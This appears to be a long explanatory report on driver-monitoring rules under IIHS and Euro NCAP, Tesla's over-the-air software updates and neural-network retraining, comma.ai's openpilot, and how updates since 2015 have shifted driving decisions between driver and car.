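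Driver-monitoring systems can interpret closed eyes more easily than open ones. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. Drowsiness and the effects of alcohol or drugs are harder to detect, so a system may spend up to ten minutes at the start of each journey learning how the person drives.

Even a perfect eye tracker measures only where the eyes are pointing. Drivers can look at brake lights while thinking about something else, and a camera may not distinguish them from drivers who are about to brake. A camera aimed at the face may also miss what the hands are doing. A torque sensor and a camera together can rule out some kinds of inattention, but they can't confirm that the driver is paying attention to the traffic.

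Once the car classifies the driver as inattentive, it should give increasingly urgent warnings and then act. The table compares IIHS's 2024 requirements, as reported in its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), with Euro NCAP's rules of July 2026. The distances assume a steady 120 km/h.

| Stage | IIHS, 2024 | Euro NCAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | Two kinds of alert, such as sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds (333 metres) | Visual warning plus sound or vibration after a look away of 3 to 4 seconds (100 to 133 metres) |
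| Escalation | A third kind of alert, or a slowdown, before 20 seconds (667 metres) | Driver counts as unresponsive if the eyes don't return within 3 seconds of the warning (200 to 233 metres in total) |
| Emergency action | Slowdown begins within 35 seconds (1,167 metres) | Emergency function begins within 5 seconds of a further warning (up to about 400 metres in total) |

These are conditions for earning points, and a manufacturer can sell a car that fails them. The columns also cover slightly different situations, because IIHS tests partial automation, while these Euro NCAP rules also apply to manual driving. Still, a car that barely met the IIHS limits would travel more than a kilometre before it began to slow down.

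The last stages are lockout and a safe stop. IIHS wants the car to call for help and to keep the driver from restarting the automation for the rest of the drive. Euro NCAP's emergency function slows the car to a stop or to below 10 km/h while keeping its distance from the traffic ahead. The car may stay in its lane or move to a slower lane, the hard shoulder or an emergency area. Staying in its lane is the easiest option to engineer, but it can leave the car stopped in the middle of a motorway.

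Euro NCAP also rewards cars that use the monitoring data to adjust their own safety systems. When the driver has looked away for no more than a second, the collision warning or automatic braking should switch to a more sensitive setting that triggers at least 0.2 seconds earlier. A car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, so the gain is modest, but it doesn't depend on the driver obeying a warning.

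### How the safeguards score

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards. It tested how 14 systems reacted when the camera had no clear view of the driver's face, when the driver looked down, and when the driver's hands were off the wheel. For hands-free systems, it also had the driver hold a foam block the size of a phone. No system was rated good. Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor.

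IIHS found large differences in how quickly the systems responded. When a test driver looked away and held the foam block in both hands, Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems gave at most one kind of alert in the first 15 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels half a kilometre. Two Genesis systems and the simpler of two Lexus systems took no emergency action when the driver ignored repeated warnings.

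The overall ratings don't show some of these differences. In IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, Super Cruise was the only system with a good score for emergency procedures, but its driver monitoring was poor. Ford's two systems had the best monitoring scores but were poor overall. They also scored poorly on safety features, a category that includes whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened. The monitoring score is therefore a better guide than the overall rating to how well a car detects inattention.

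The ratings are also old by software standards. The Tesla versions that IIHS tested predated a recall in December 2023, and updates can change the monitoring in any of these cars. IIHS expected quick improvements, but in January 2026 its table still listed the same 14 systems. The criteria for its 2026 awards, which IIHS (2026) published in March, include crash tests, headlights and crash prevention but no safeguard rating, so a car can win the top award without one.

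Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 100 points for how much it assists with the driving and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged. If the assistance score is higher, the engagement score counts instead. A car with 90 points for assistance and 65 for engagement therefore gets 65, and its maker can't raise that result by improving the steering unless it also improves driver engagement. A second score, for safety backup, covers system failures, unresponsive drivers and collision avoidance.

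Driver monitoring provides only a quarter of the engagement points. The rest come from the information given to buyers, the displays that show what the system is doing, and the way the car responds when the driver steers. A system earns 10 points for having "assist" in its name, none for "auto" or "pilot", and five for checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel. A good engagement score is therefore weaker evidence of good monitoring than it may seem.

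Awan (2025) reported that the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X received the top grade, "very good", in Euro NCAP's 2025 round, while the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 did less well. The EX30 stayed in assisted mode even after repeated hands-off warnings, according to *Euro NCAP reveals 2025's best and worst assisted driving systems* (2025). It scored 62% for assistance competence, which measures the balance between assistance and driver engagement. The Mazda CX-80 also scored 62%, but its 79% for safety backup helped it earn a "good" grade. Safety backup helps when the driver has stopped paying attention, but it doesn't make the driver a better supervisor.

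Euro NCAP published the first results under its 2026 rules for whole cars in July. Its *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT both earned five stars. Euro NCAP found that the iX3's driver monitoring scored well for both distraction and impairment, and its *ZEEKR 7GT* (2026) reports the same for the Zeekr. These cars show that manufacturers can do well under stricter rules, but the evidence comes partly from the manufacturers, because Euro NCAP reviews a file that each company submits and has a laboratory spot-check some of the claims.

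### Can strict monitoring make supervision good enough?

One argument for optimism is that the worst lapses are also the easiest to detect. A camera can watch the driver continuously, and a driver can't read a long message or sleep for a kilometre if the car warns them after four seconds of inattention and slows down soon afterwards. IIHS's president, David Harkey, noted in 2024 that at least one system performed well in each category, so the fixes already existed, and that some might need only a software update. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an article about a visit to the institute, also recommends monitoring to keep drivers' eyes on the road.

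Even strict distraction rules have to allow ordinary glances. Besides single long looks away, Euro NCAP counts repeated glances as a distraction once they add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. A driver who looked away for nine seconds in every 30, but always for less than three seconds at a time, would stay within both limits. At 120 km/h, that driver would cover about 300 metres of every kilometre without looking at the road. Tighter limits would catch more of this, but they would also produce more warnings for drivers checking a mirror or reading a sign.

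More warnings can make drivers like a system less. In *Why's my car beeping and bonging at me?*, a magazine test of seven cars, Gibson (2026) says driver monitoring and speed warnings are "making car owners mad". Acceptance seems to depend on the design, since IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that manufacturers may win drivers over fairly easily. Euro NCAP lets a car silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems when the driver is distracted. Some drivers deliberately defeat monitoring, whatever its design.

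IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash records and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions, and Harkey compared it to "power windows or heated seats". The clearest results came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years, so they are weak evidence about the strictest monitoring now on sale. But Jessica Jermakian, IIHS's senior vice president of vehicle research, has since told Motor1 that the institute sees no benefit from technology such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that people using it are more likely to be distracted.

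A fair test would compare crashes in cars with strict monitoring and in otherwise similar cars with lax monitoring. The 2025 and 2026 ratings can't replace that test, because they measure whether the car detects a driver who looks away, not whether a driver who looks ahead will notice in time a failure that comes without warning. Strict monitoring probably makes supervision safer by cutting short the longest lapses in attention. It is still unproven that strict monitoring makes supervision adequate, and the calculation for a car approaching a queue at 120 km/h counts against it.

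Giving drivers more to do may help keep them engaged when monitoring doesn't. IIHS said in 2024 that two of its studies had found drivers disengaging despite monitoring and reminders, and suggested cooperative steering as one remedy. Euro NCAP now gives 25 points for how a car responds when its driver steers and 25 for monitoring the driver.

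## How does a remote update reach the car, and what can it change?

An over-the-air update can change how a car drives, monitors its driver and responds to the driver's steering. In summer 2026, Tesla updated the driving software in its older cars, which had been running version 12.6 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, since early 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*, the new version, v14 Lite, could also park and reverse, and Tesla promised "significantly improved safety".

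### From the factory to the driveway

A typical update has eight steps. The last column shows what a Tesla owner can choose, according to Tesla's manual page *Software Updates*.

| Step | What happens | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Engineers turn code and trained networks into files for each type of onboard computer | None |
| Test | Engineers run the software in simulation, on recorded drives and in test cars | None |
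| Sign | The manufacturer adds a digital signature | None |
| Staged release | A few cars get the update first, then more | "Advanced" for more releases, or "Standard" to wait until others have installed them |
| Download | The car fetches the files, usually over Wi-Fi | Whether to connect to Wi-Fi |
| Consent | The screen offers the update | Install now, at a set time, or automatically at 2 a.m. |
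| Installation | The parked car replaces its software, often in about 30 minutes | None |
| Return to the old version | The manufacturer can send the earlier software again | None |

A digital signature lets the car check that an update came from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's computer reduces the update to a short number, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into the signature. The car holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, and it rejects any update that fails the check. This keeps out tampered files, but a badly designed update from the manufacturer will still pass.

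A staged release limits how many cars a bad update can reach. Tesla first sent v14 Lite to early-access drivers, whom Electrek describes as influencers and people with high scores on Tesla's measure of safe driving. The wide release followed on 21 July, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite tied to rising HW3 computer failures, owners report* (2026). Careful drivers may correct a mistake before anyone realises how serious it could have been, which can make an update look safer in its first weeks than it is.

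To guard against a failed installation, many computers put the new software in spare storage and keep the old version intact. If the new version won't start, the computer goes back to the old one. This doesn't help if the new version starts normally but drives worse.

Owners have a say mostly in when an update is installed. Tesla's update screen stays until the owner installs the update. Owners who refuse may lose access to some features, and the warranty doesn't cover harm that results from not installing. Owners can't reliably refuse by staying off Wi-Fi, because Tesla sometimes sends updates over the mobile network and may install them when it services the car.

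Rivian, another American maker of electric cars, makes it easier to decline an update. *Software Updates*, in Rivian's R1T pickup guide, says the owner can read the details first and then install the update, schedule it or clear the message with "Not Now". Tesla's manual tells owners to read the release notes after installation, when they can no longer undo the update. With either make, one person may consent for everyone who uses the car, and a partner who borrows it later may never see the notes.

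Tesla can reverse an update. InsideEVs reported that in October 2021 the company withdrew version 10.3 of its FSD test software and restored 10.2 less than a day after release. Drivers had complained about false collision warnings, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed on an interaction with a power-saving mode.

### What the manufacturer can change

An update can contain new code, which programmers write, or new weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to a camera image. FSD v14.3, released for newer Teslas in April 2026, changed both. According to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), an article on an enthusiast site, Tesla rebuilt the programs that translate the network for the car's chip and run it, which made reactions 20% faster. It also replaced the part of the network that turns camera images into a description of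 the scene.

Faster code can change how the car drives even if the network makes the same decisions. If an update cuts the software's reaction time from 0.25 to 0.2 seconds, a car at 120 km/h starts braking 1.7 metres sooner.

A setting is a single number or switch, such as the minimum gap in the overtaking example, which the manufacturer can change from six seconds to four without rewriting or retraining anything else. A corrected map can also change how fast a car drives on a particular street, even though the driving software stays the same. Lambert reported in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (2026) that Tesla is building its own maps to correct problems with speed limits and parking.

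The manufacturer can also give each region its own version of the software. According to Tesla's *Feature Availability Statement*, features vary with the region, the car's configuration, the options bought and the software version, so a car may not work exactly as its manual describes. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving (FSD) "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but American drivers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

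A new feature name doesn't show whether an update has changed how the car drives. Update 2026.8.6 renamed Navigate on Autopilot to "Navigate on Autosteer", but features would behave as before, according to its notes, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *2026.8.6 Software Update*. FSD v14.3 both changed how the car drives and renamed Autopilot to "Self-Driving" on the screen, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*.

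A manufacturer can suspend a function that the owner already has. Torque News describes a Tesla whose Autopilot computer overheated in cool weather. According to the owner, Tesla sent that one car a patch that stopped the car from warming its battery on the way to a fast charger, and later sent a fix to all affected cars of the same type. This single account suggests that Tesla can target an update at one car.

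### Who keeps access

A manufacturer can also make a function available only to drivers who pay. Tesla used to sell FSD for $8,000 outright or $99 a month, so the one-time price equalled nearly seven years of monthly payments. In January 2026, Musk announced that FSD would be available only by subscription after 14 February, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). The change has not reached every market. In China, Tesla was still selling the system outright for 64,000 yuan in early December, amid rumours of a switch to subscriptions, according to 王工拆车's *特斯拉FSD6.4万买断或取消，拟改按月订阅* (2026).

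A subscriber has access only for as long as Tesla offers it, at a price Tesla sets. Barrientos reports in *Tesla Kills FSD Ownership, Forces $99 Monthly Subscription* that Musk has said the $99 price is temporary, and that automatic steering is no longer free on 2026 models. Tesla had 1.74 million FSD subscribers in October, Stumpf reported in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*. Bloomberg noted that Musk's pay depends partly on subscriptions growing to a target of 10 million, so the company has a reason to put more functions behind the monthly fee.

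Buying the software outright gave owners more security, but it never let them decide what the software did. Subscribers have one advantage, because they can stop paying if an update makes the car worse, while a buyer who has already paid $8,000 has less to gain by giving the system up. But a subscriber who cancels loses the system and doesn't get the earlier version back.

### How drivers' behaviour becomes software

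Cars on the road also supply data for later versions of the software. A manufacturer can run new software in the background of customers' cars, a method called shadow mode. The software receives the camera images and works out what it would do, but does not control the car. If it would have braked where the driver kept going, the disagreement can trigger a recording. Hard braking or a driver overriding the active system can also trigger one.

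The car saves a short clip around the event and uploads it later. Keeping all the video would be impractical, because a million cars driven for an hour a day would record a million hours per camera each day, most of it uneventful.

People or software then label the clips. Tesla has had hundreds of employees marking signs and objects in short videos. If the network is learning to drive, the driver's own actions can serve as the label. In the earlier steering example, the software chose 4 degrees left (+4) and the driver chose 2 degrees right (−2). Training can measure the mistake like this:

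error = (network's angle − driver's angle)²

Here the error is 6² = 36. A training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it and repeats this over a huge number of clips. The manufacturer tests and releases the new network, and the cars start collecting disagreements with it.

A disagreement between the driver and the software doesn't show which was right. In the crash in Katy, Texas, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, and a network should not learn to do that. So engineers must choose which driving the network should imitate, and their choice affects how the car behaves. If they favour clips of drivers who pull out into small gaps, the network will tend to do the same, even though nobody wrote a rule about gaps.

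FSD's October 2025 version was supposed to include training data from Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin, according to *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ software under investigation for traffic safety violations*. Data from taxis in one city can therefore affect how private cars drive elsewhere.

### When a network replaced the rules

Before 2024, Tesla used neural networks mainly to recognise lanes, vehicles and signs. Programmers wrote many of the rules that determined what the car did next. Version 12 of its driving software replaced most of those rules with an end-to-end network, which is trained to turn camera images into driving decisions.

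A programmer can make a hand-written rule leave a larger gap by changing one number, say from six to eight. An end-to-end network may not contain such a number. The gap it leaves depends on many weights that also affect other decisions, so engineers correct the gap by changing the training examples and retraining the network.

An invented network with only two weights shows what can go wrong. It scores dark patches on the road and brakes if the score is at least 0.5:

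score = a × darkness + b × height

A shadow and a tyre lying on the road both have a darkness of 0.8, but the shadow has no height and the tyre has a height of 0.3.

| Version | Shadow | Tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Original (a = 0.7, b = 0.2) | 0.56: brakes needlessly | 0.62: brakes |
| Retrained on shadows (a = 0.5, b = 0.2) | 0.40: keeps going | 0.46: hits the tyre |
| Retrained on shadows and tyres (a = 0.5, b = 0.4) | 0.40: keeps going | 0.52: brakes |

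The first retraining fixes the fault that drivers complained about but creates a worse one. A real network has far more weights, so engineers can't find such side effects by reading the weights.

This also limits what release notes can tell drivers. In the v14 Lite notes, included in Alvarez's *Tesla releases FSD V14 Lite for Hardware 3 vehicles* (2026), Tesla promises "fewer false slowdowns" but doesn't mention whether the car now also brakes later for some real obstacles. Tesla can describe the changes it intended and those it measured, but a network contains no list of its behaviours for Tesla to copy into the notes.

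An owner with a page of release notes knows much less about what has changed in a car than the manufacturer does, and even the manufacturer can be slow to list the changes. In August 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, gave Tesla six more weeks to answer part of an information request. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla needed the time to identify "all modifications, changes, and updates" and compile supporting information. The delay doesn't prove that Tesla's records were poor, because Tesla also had to gather documents.

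Hand-written software can also fail unexpectedly. The false warnings in 2021 came from an update released more than two years before version 12. But Musk named the cause a day after the rollback, while tracing a network's mistake to its training examples is usually much harder.

### Testing for side effects

Engineers check for side effects with regression tests, which put the new version through situations that the old one handled well. In the example, these tests would reveal the new fault if they included a tyre on the road, but not if they included only shadows.

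Replaying recorded drives is a cheap way to test new software, but the recording doesn't change in response to what the software does. If the new version steers left where the original car went straight, the next image still shows the view from the original path. A simulator can redraw the view and move the other traffic, but the accuracy of its results depends on how realistically it imitates other road users.

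Rare faults are especially difficult to find in testing. Suppose an update adds a fault that occurs on average once in a million kilometres. Employees who drive a total of 100,000 kilometres have about a 10% chance of encountering it. If a million customers then drive 40 kilometres each per day, the fault will occur about 40 times on the first day. A staged release to 10,000 cars covers 400,000 kilometres a day, which gives about a one-in-three chance that the fault will appear on the first day.

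To be 95% confident that a fault occurs less than once in a million kilometres, the manufacturer needs about three million kilometres without an occurrence, assuming that someone would notice and report any that happened. Those 10,000 cars would take seven and a half days to drive that far. Until then, customers are helping to test the update, and their supervision is the main protection against any faults the engineers have missed.

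Distance driven with one software version is weaker evidence about how the next one drives. Tesla released v14 Lite widely on 21 July. By 10 August, v14.1 Lite was reaching cars, according to Basenor's *FSD v14.1 Lite Hits HW3 in 2026.21.6* (2026), a post by a company that sells Tesla accessories. Basenor's *Tesla FSD v14.2 Lite Rolls Out to HW3* (2026) records the next version on 9 September. Tesla can apply evidence from one version to the next only if the driving hasn't changed in ways that matter, and retraining makes that harder to know.

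### One product name, two computers

Two Teslas with FSD (Supervised) can run different software. Basenor reported that in August 2026, update 2026.21.6 brought v14.3.7 to cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, and v14.1 Lite to cars with the older Hardware 3. By September, newer cars were getting Automatic Collision Evasion, which Basenor did not list among the older cars' features.

According to Musk, the older computer reads data from memory at only about 15% of the newer one's speed. The computer has to read a large network's weights again for each decision. If the newer computer can make 30 decisions a second (an invented figure), the older one can make only 4.5 with the same network. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 7.4 metres between decisions instead of 1.1.

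Tesla used distillation, which means training a small network to copy a larger one. The small network learns to match the larger network's output instead of a human driver's steering angle. It can pick up skills that would be hard to learn from scratch, but it may also copy the larger network's mistakes and add some of its own. Even a perfect copy could drive differently in an older car because its cameras are less detailed.

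The update may also have strained the older computers. In August, owners reported computer temperatures of up to 102°C after installing v14 Lite (Stumpf, *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*). FSD switches off above 90°C and stays unavailable until the computer cools, so the driver has to take over. Some owners said they needed a new computer. The reports are anecdotal, and Stumpf found no official explanation or evidence of how common the problem is.

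Updates can't remove every limit of old hardware. Tesla had told buyers since 2019 that their cars had everything needed to drive themselves. In April 2026, Musk told investors that cars built before 2024 did not, according to Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026). The article put the number of affected cars at about 3.5 million. Tesla offered owners discounted trade-ins or replacement of the computer, cameras and wiring, but gave no price or date for the replacement. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reported that in October the company skipped a question about free upgrades while promising unsupervised driving with its v15 software around the second quarter of 2027.

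Other carmakers will probably face the same problem. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, told Axios that cars may stay on the road for a dozen or more years after their computers become obsolete. When a manufacturer stops sending updates, any faults in the last version stay in the car.

### When the owner chooses the software

With openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the American company comma.ai, the owner can choose the driving software. The company sells a $999 device that attaches to the windscreen and connects to the car's electronics. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), the program controls both steering and speed in some models, but in others it only centres the car in the lane, while the factory system handles following distance and braking.

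Openpilot also uses an end-to-end network, which comma.ai trains on drives that users upload. But its code is public, so other programmers can publish modified versions, called forks, that an owner can install instead. The owner gains a choice that Tesla doesn't offer, but has to judge whether the fork's programmers have tested their changes properly.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 30,000 comma.ai devices and the openpilot software. It cited five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles, in which three people died and 11 were injured, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). In one crash in Louisiana, a Toyota RAV4 hit a parked police car and two people in its back seat died. The Toyota was running a fork of openpilot called FrogPilot, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026).

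That doesn't show that the fork caused the crash. Comma.ai limits how hard its own version can brake and acknowledges that stationary vehicles in the lane can be a problem. Whether forks are more dangerous than the original also can't be determined from five crashes without figures for how far people drive with each. In the Louisiana case, Toyota built the car, comma.ai built the device and other programmers modified the software, so investigators have to establish whose code was running before they can look for a fault in it.

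## Which decisions have updates moved between driver and car?

Since 2015, Tesla has used updates to change which decisions its customers' cars make, which they leave to the driver and which need the driver's permission. Most of the changes in the table moved a decision towards the car, but in 2016 Tesla twice made drivers do more.

| Decision | Before | After | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
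| Steering within a motorway lane | Driver | Software, once the driver switches it on | October 2015 | Relieves drivers of tedious and dangerous work |
| Top speed with automatic steering on small roads | Driver | Driver, up to a cap set by Tesla | January 2016 | Stops people doing "crazy things" |
| How long to leave the wheel alone | Driver, with a first warning after up to five minutes | Driver, with earlier warnings and a lockout | September 2016 | Experienced drivers were ignoring warnings |
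| Changing lanes to follow a route or pass slower traffic | Driver | Software proposes, driver confirms | October 2018 | Makes an unfamiliar route easier to follow |
| Whether a proposed lane change goes ahead | Driver, by confirming | Software, unless the driver cancels (optional) | April 2019 | "More seamless" guidance |
| Turning, giving way and stopping in towns | Driver | Software, while the driver supervises | October 2020 to November 2022 | Tesla had sold the feature in advance |
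| What counts as paying attention | Tesla, mainly by steering torque | Tesla, mainly by camera | 2024 | Fewer reminders to touch the wheel |
| Maximum speed | Driver, as a number | Software, guided by a style the driver picks | October 2025 | Fits the driver's preferred style |

### Automatic steering and the first limits

On 14 October 2015, Tesla began sending version 7.0 of its software to as many as 60,000 Model S owners, according to CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015). The update let cars with the right sensors steer themselves within a motorway lane, but drivers still had to tap the indicator to start each lane change. In a blog post quoted by GPS World, Tesla wrote that the driver was "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car".

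Some owners soon posted videos of their stunts with the car steering itself. Teslarati reported that Musk wanted to stop people doing "crazy things", and in January 2016 Tesla announced new limits (Reuters, *Tesla Puts Curbs on Hands-Free Cars*, 2016). With automatic steering on, the car would now exceed the speed limit by no more than 10 km/h on residential roads and roads without a centre divider. It would slow down on entering such a road even if the driver raised the set speed, according to Tesla's *Model S Software Release Notes v7.1* (2016). For example, if the limit was 80 km/h and the driver set 110, the car would do 90.

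After this update, someone who wanted to do 110 on that road had to do more of the driving, and Tesla, rather than the driver, decided how fast the car could go when it steered itself. The update also let the software make some smaller decisions about speed. When the driver pulled the cruise-control lever, the car chose the higher of its current speed and the speed limit plus the driver's preferred margin. A car doing 100 km/h in a 110 zone, with a preferred margin of 5, would therefore speed up to 115.

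The driver still decided where to use the system. NHTSA (2017) found that the software did not restrict automatic steering to certain types of road, although Tesla told owners in the manual not to use it on city streets.

The speed cap depended on how Tesla's software classified a road, as the NTSB found when it investigated a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used a road without a centre divider, where the software let the car exceed the limit by at most 5 mph. The crash happened on a road with a strip of earth down the middle, where the software allowed up to 90 mph (145 km/h) although the limit was 65 mph. The driver set 74 mph, and the car drove at that speed into a lorry crossing the road. Neither road was the kind of limited-access motorway for which Tesla's manual recommended automatic steering.

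### The stronger warnings of 2016

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the Williston driver's last trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. The driver never let them reach the second, louder chime. Under version 7.1, a driver could reset the sequence by touching the wheel, as often as they liked.

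Tesla changed how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning with version 8, released on 23 September 2016. Above 45 mph (72 km/h), version 7.1 had given its first warning after one to five minutes. On roads Tesla considered suitable, version 8 gave it after three minutes if there was a vehicle ahead and two if there wasn't, according to the NTSB. At 120 km/h, a car covers six kilometres in three minutes, so even the stricter version allowed long stretches without hands on the wheel. At lower speeds, where version 7.1 had given warnings only on certain curves, version 8 gave one after ten minutes.

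Musk had announced a one-minute wait when there was no vehicle ahead, according to Fortune (2016). The NTSB's figure of two minutes is probably closer to what drivers got, because it describes the software after release.

Version 8 also introduced a lockout. After three warnings, the driver lost automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car, according to the NTSB. NHTSA says the lockout lasted for the rest of the drive and applied to drivers who didn't respond adequately. The software could now withhold automatic steering from a driver who wanted it.

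A three-warning limit might have ended the Williston driver's use of Autopilot before the crash. But the driver might instead have learned to touch the wheel sooner, which would not have helped them see the lorry.

Musk justified the stricter rules by arguing that drivers who had grown comfortable with Autopilot through experience were the ones who repeatedly ignored its warnings. "It's not the neophytes, it's the experts," he said, according to CarAdvice's *Hands-on*. Six years later, he treated experience as a reason to give drivers fewer warnings.

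### Lane changes with and without confirmation

In October 2018, Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot, which follows a planned route along motorways. The software could propose a lane change, but the car changed lanes only after the driver confirmed with the indicator stalk. In the announcement, reprinted by Electrek, Tesla promised that later versions would let customers skip this step.

From 3 April 2019, Tesla drivers could switch off the requirement to confirm lane changes in the settings, and the car would then change lanes by itself. According to Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019), the car would first show a message, and the driver could add a chime or, in newer cars, a vibration of the steering wheel. The driver could cancel the lane change with the indicator or the touchscreen. The car also had to detect hands on the wheel before it changed lanes.

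A driver who does nothing now gets a different result. In the earlier overtaking example, suppose a car approaching from behind will arrive in five seconds and the driver is looking elsewhere. The car stays behind the lorry if confirmation is on, but pulls out if confirmation is off and the software accepts the gap. The driver has a veto in both cases, but with confirmation off has to notice the problem in time to use it.

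Tesla supported the change with figures from its customers and testers, who had driven more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot and completed more than nine million suggested lane changes, or about one every seven miles. In almost all of that driving, a person had approved each lane change, so the figures provide little evidence about what happens when approval isn't required.

Tesla's more relevant evidence was a trial of just over half a million miles (about 800,000 kilometres) with lane-change confirmation switched off. If switching it off caused an average of one dangerous lane change per million kilometres, the trial would have had about a 55% chance of including even one.

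After reviewing cases in which drivers took over, Tesla concluded that the two versions were comparably safe "when used properly". Proper use includes checking the mirrors before every lane change, whether or not the car asks for confirmation. Tesla's condition therefore leaves out much of the risk, because confirmation matters most for drivers who don't check.

Tesla let drivers decide whether to keep confirmation. It stayed on by default, according to the company's manual page *Navigate on Autopilot*, so owners had to choose to turn it off.

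### From city streets to parking spaces

In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of American customers a test version of FSD that could drive in towns. About 160,000 people in the United States and Canada had it by September 2022, and that November Tesla opened it to everyone in North America who had bought the package. The software now decided when to turn across oncoming traffic and when to give way, decisions seldom needed on a motorway. In its 2016 manual, Tesla had told owners not to use automatic steering on this kind of street.

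Version 14.1, released on 7 October 2025, gave the software more to do at the start and end of a trip. A driver can start it while parked by tapping the touchscreen. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.5* (2025), drivers no longer had to press and release the brake to confirm, unless they turned that requirement on. This default was the opposite of the one Tesla chose in 2019 for lane changes, which drivers had to confirm unless they turned the requirement off.

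At the destination, the software suggests using a car park, the street, a driveway, a garage or the kerb. The driver can choose something else, and the car saves that choice for the next visit. The driving network can now also respond to blocked roads and find detours. Route choice lies outside SAE International's definition of the driving task, so Tesla's updates have begun to move decisions between driver and car that the usual definitions of driving automation don't cover.

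### A driving style instead of a maximum speed

Before version 14, the driver could set how far above the speed limit FSD was allowed to go. Version 14.1 replaced that setting with a choice of driving styles, called speed profiles. The software now chooses the speed based on the driver's selected profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. The scroll wheel, which used to adjust the maximum speed, now switches between profiles.

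The five profiles range from Sloth, the most cautious, to Mad Max, the most assertive, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next profile down.

Suppose the limit is 100 km/h and the traffic is doing 118. The speeds in this table are invented.

| Driver's choice | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Old setting, maximum 105 km/h | Up to 105 km/h | Set separately |
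| Chill | 103 km/h | Few |
| Standard | 111 km/h | Some |
| Hurry | 118 km/h | Many |

Drivers can't request a specific speed, such as 105. They also can't ask the car to keep up with the traffic but rarely change lanes, because one choice now determines both its speed and how often it changes lanes.

An update can also change how fast a profile such as "Standard" drives, whereas a maximum of 105 km/h stays the same in every version. IT之家 reports that the profiles have changed between updates, sometimes considerably. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, and others that Mad Max drove below the speed limit. The car's speed may therefore change even if the driver hasn't touched the setting for months.

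One argument for Tesla's design is that a fixed maximum speed can need repeated adjustment when traffic speeds vary, which leaves the driver less attention for the road. In August 2026, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy called the old setting an "anti pattern", programmers' term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it prevents. He had no plans to bring it back, and said Tesla was working to make FSD fit each driver's preferences.

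But software can adapt its speed and still respect a maximum. In a similar design, described in Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, drivers could choose how aggressively the car changed lanes to pass slower traffic, but it would not exceed their cruising speed. IT之家 reports that many owners want to set the maximum themselves again, now that the new design leaves that decision to the software. Some say they often have to switch FSD off because it drives at the wrong speed.

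The driver also remains responsible for the car's speed. After drivers reported on social media that the Mad Max driver assistance mode could exceed posted limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. The agency said the person at the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Owners also pay any speeding fines.

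Tesla later made the same point about the driver's responsibility in its release notes. The description of speed profiles in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.16* includes Mad Max but no statement about responsibility. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025) shows that by 23 November 2025 Tesla had added that "the driver is responsible for controlling the vehicle speed at all times". The order of events doesn't prove that NHTSA's questions prompted the addition. The statement leaves the driver fully responsible for the speed but with no way to set a maximum. A driver who dislikes the speed can choose another profile or intervene with the pedals.

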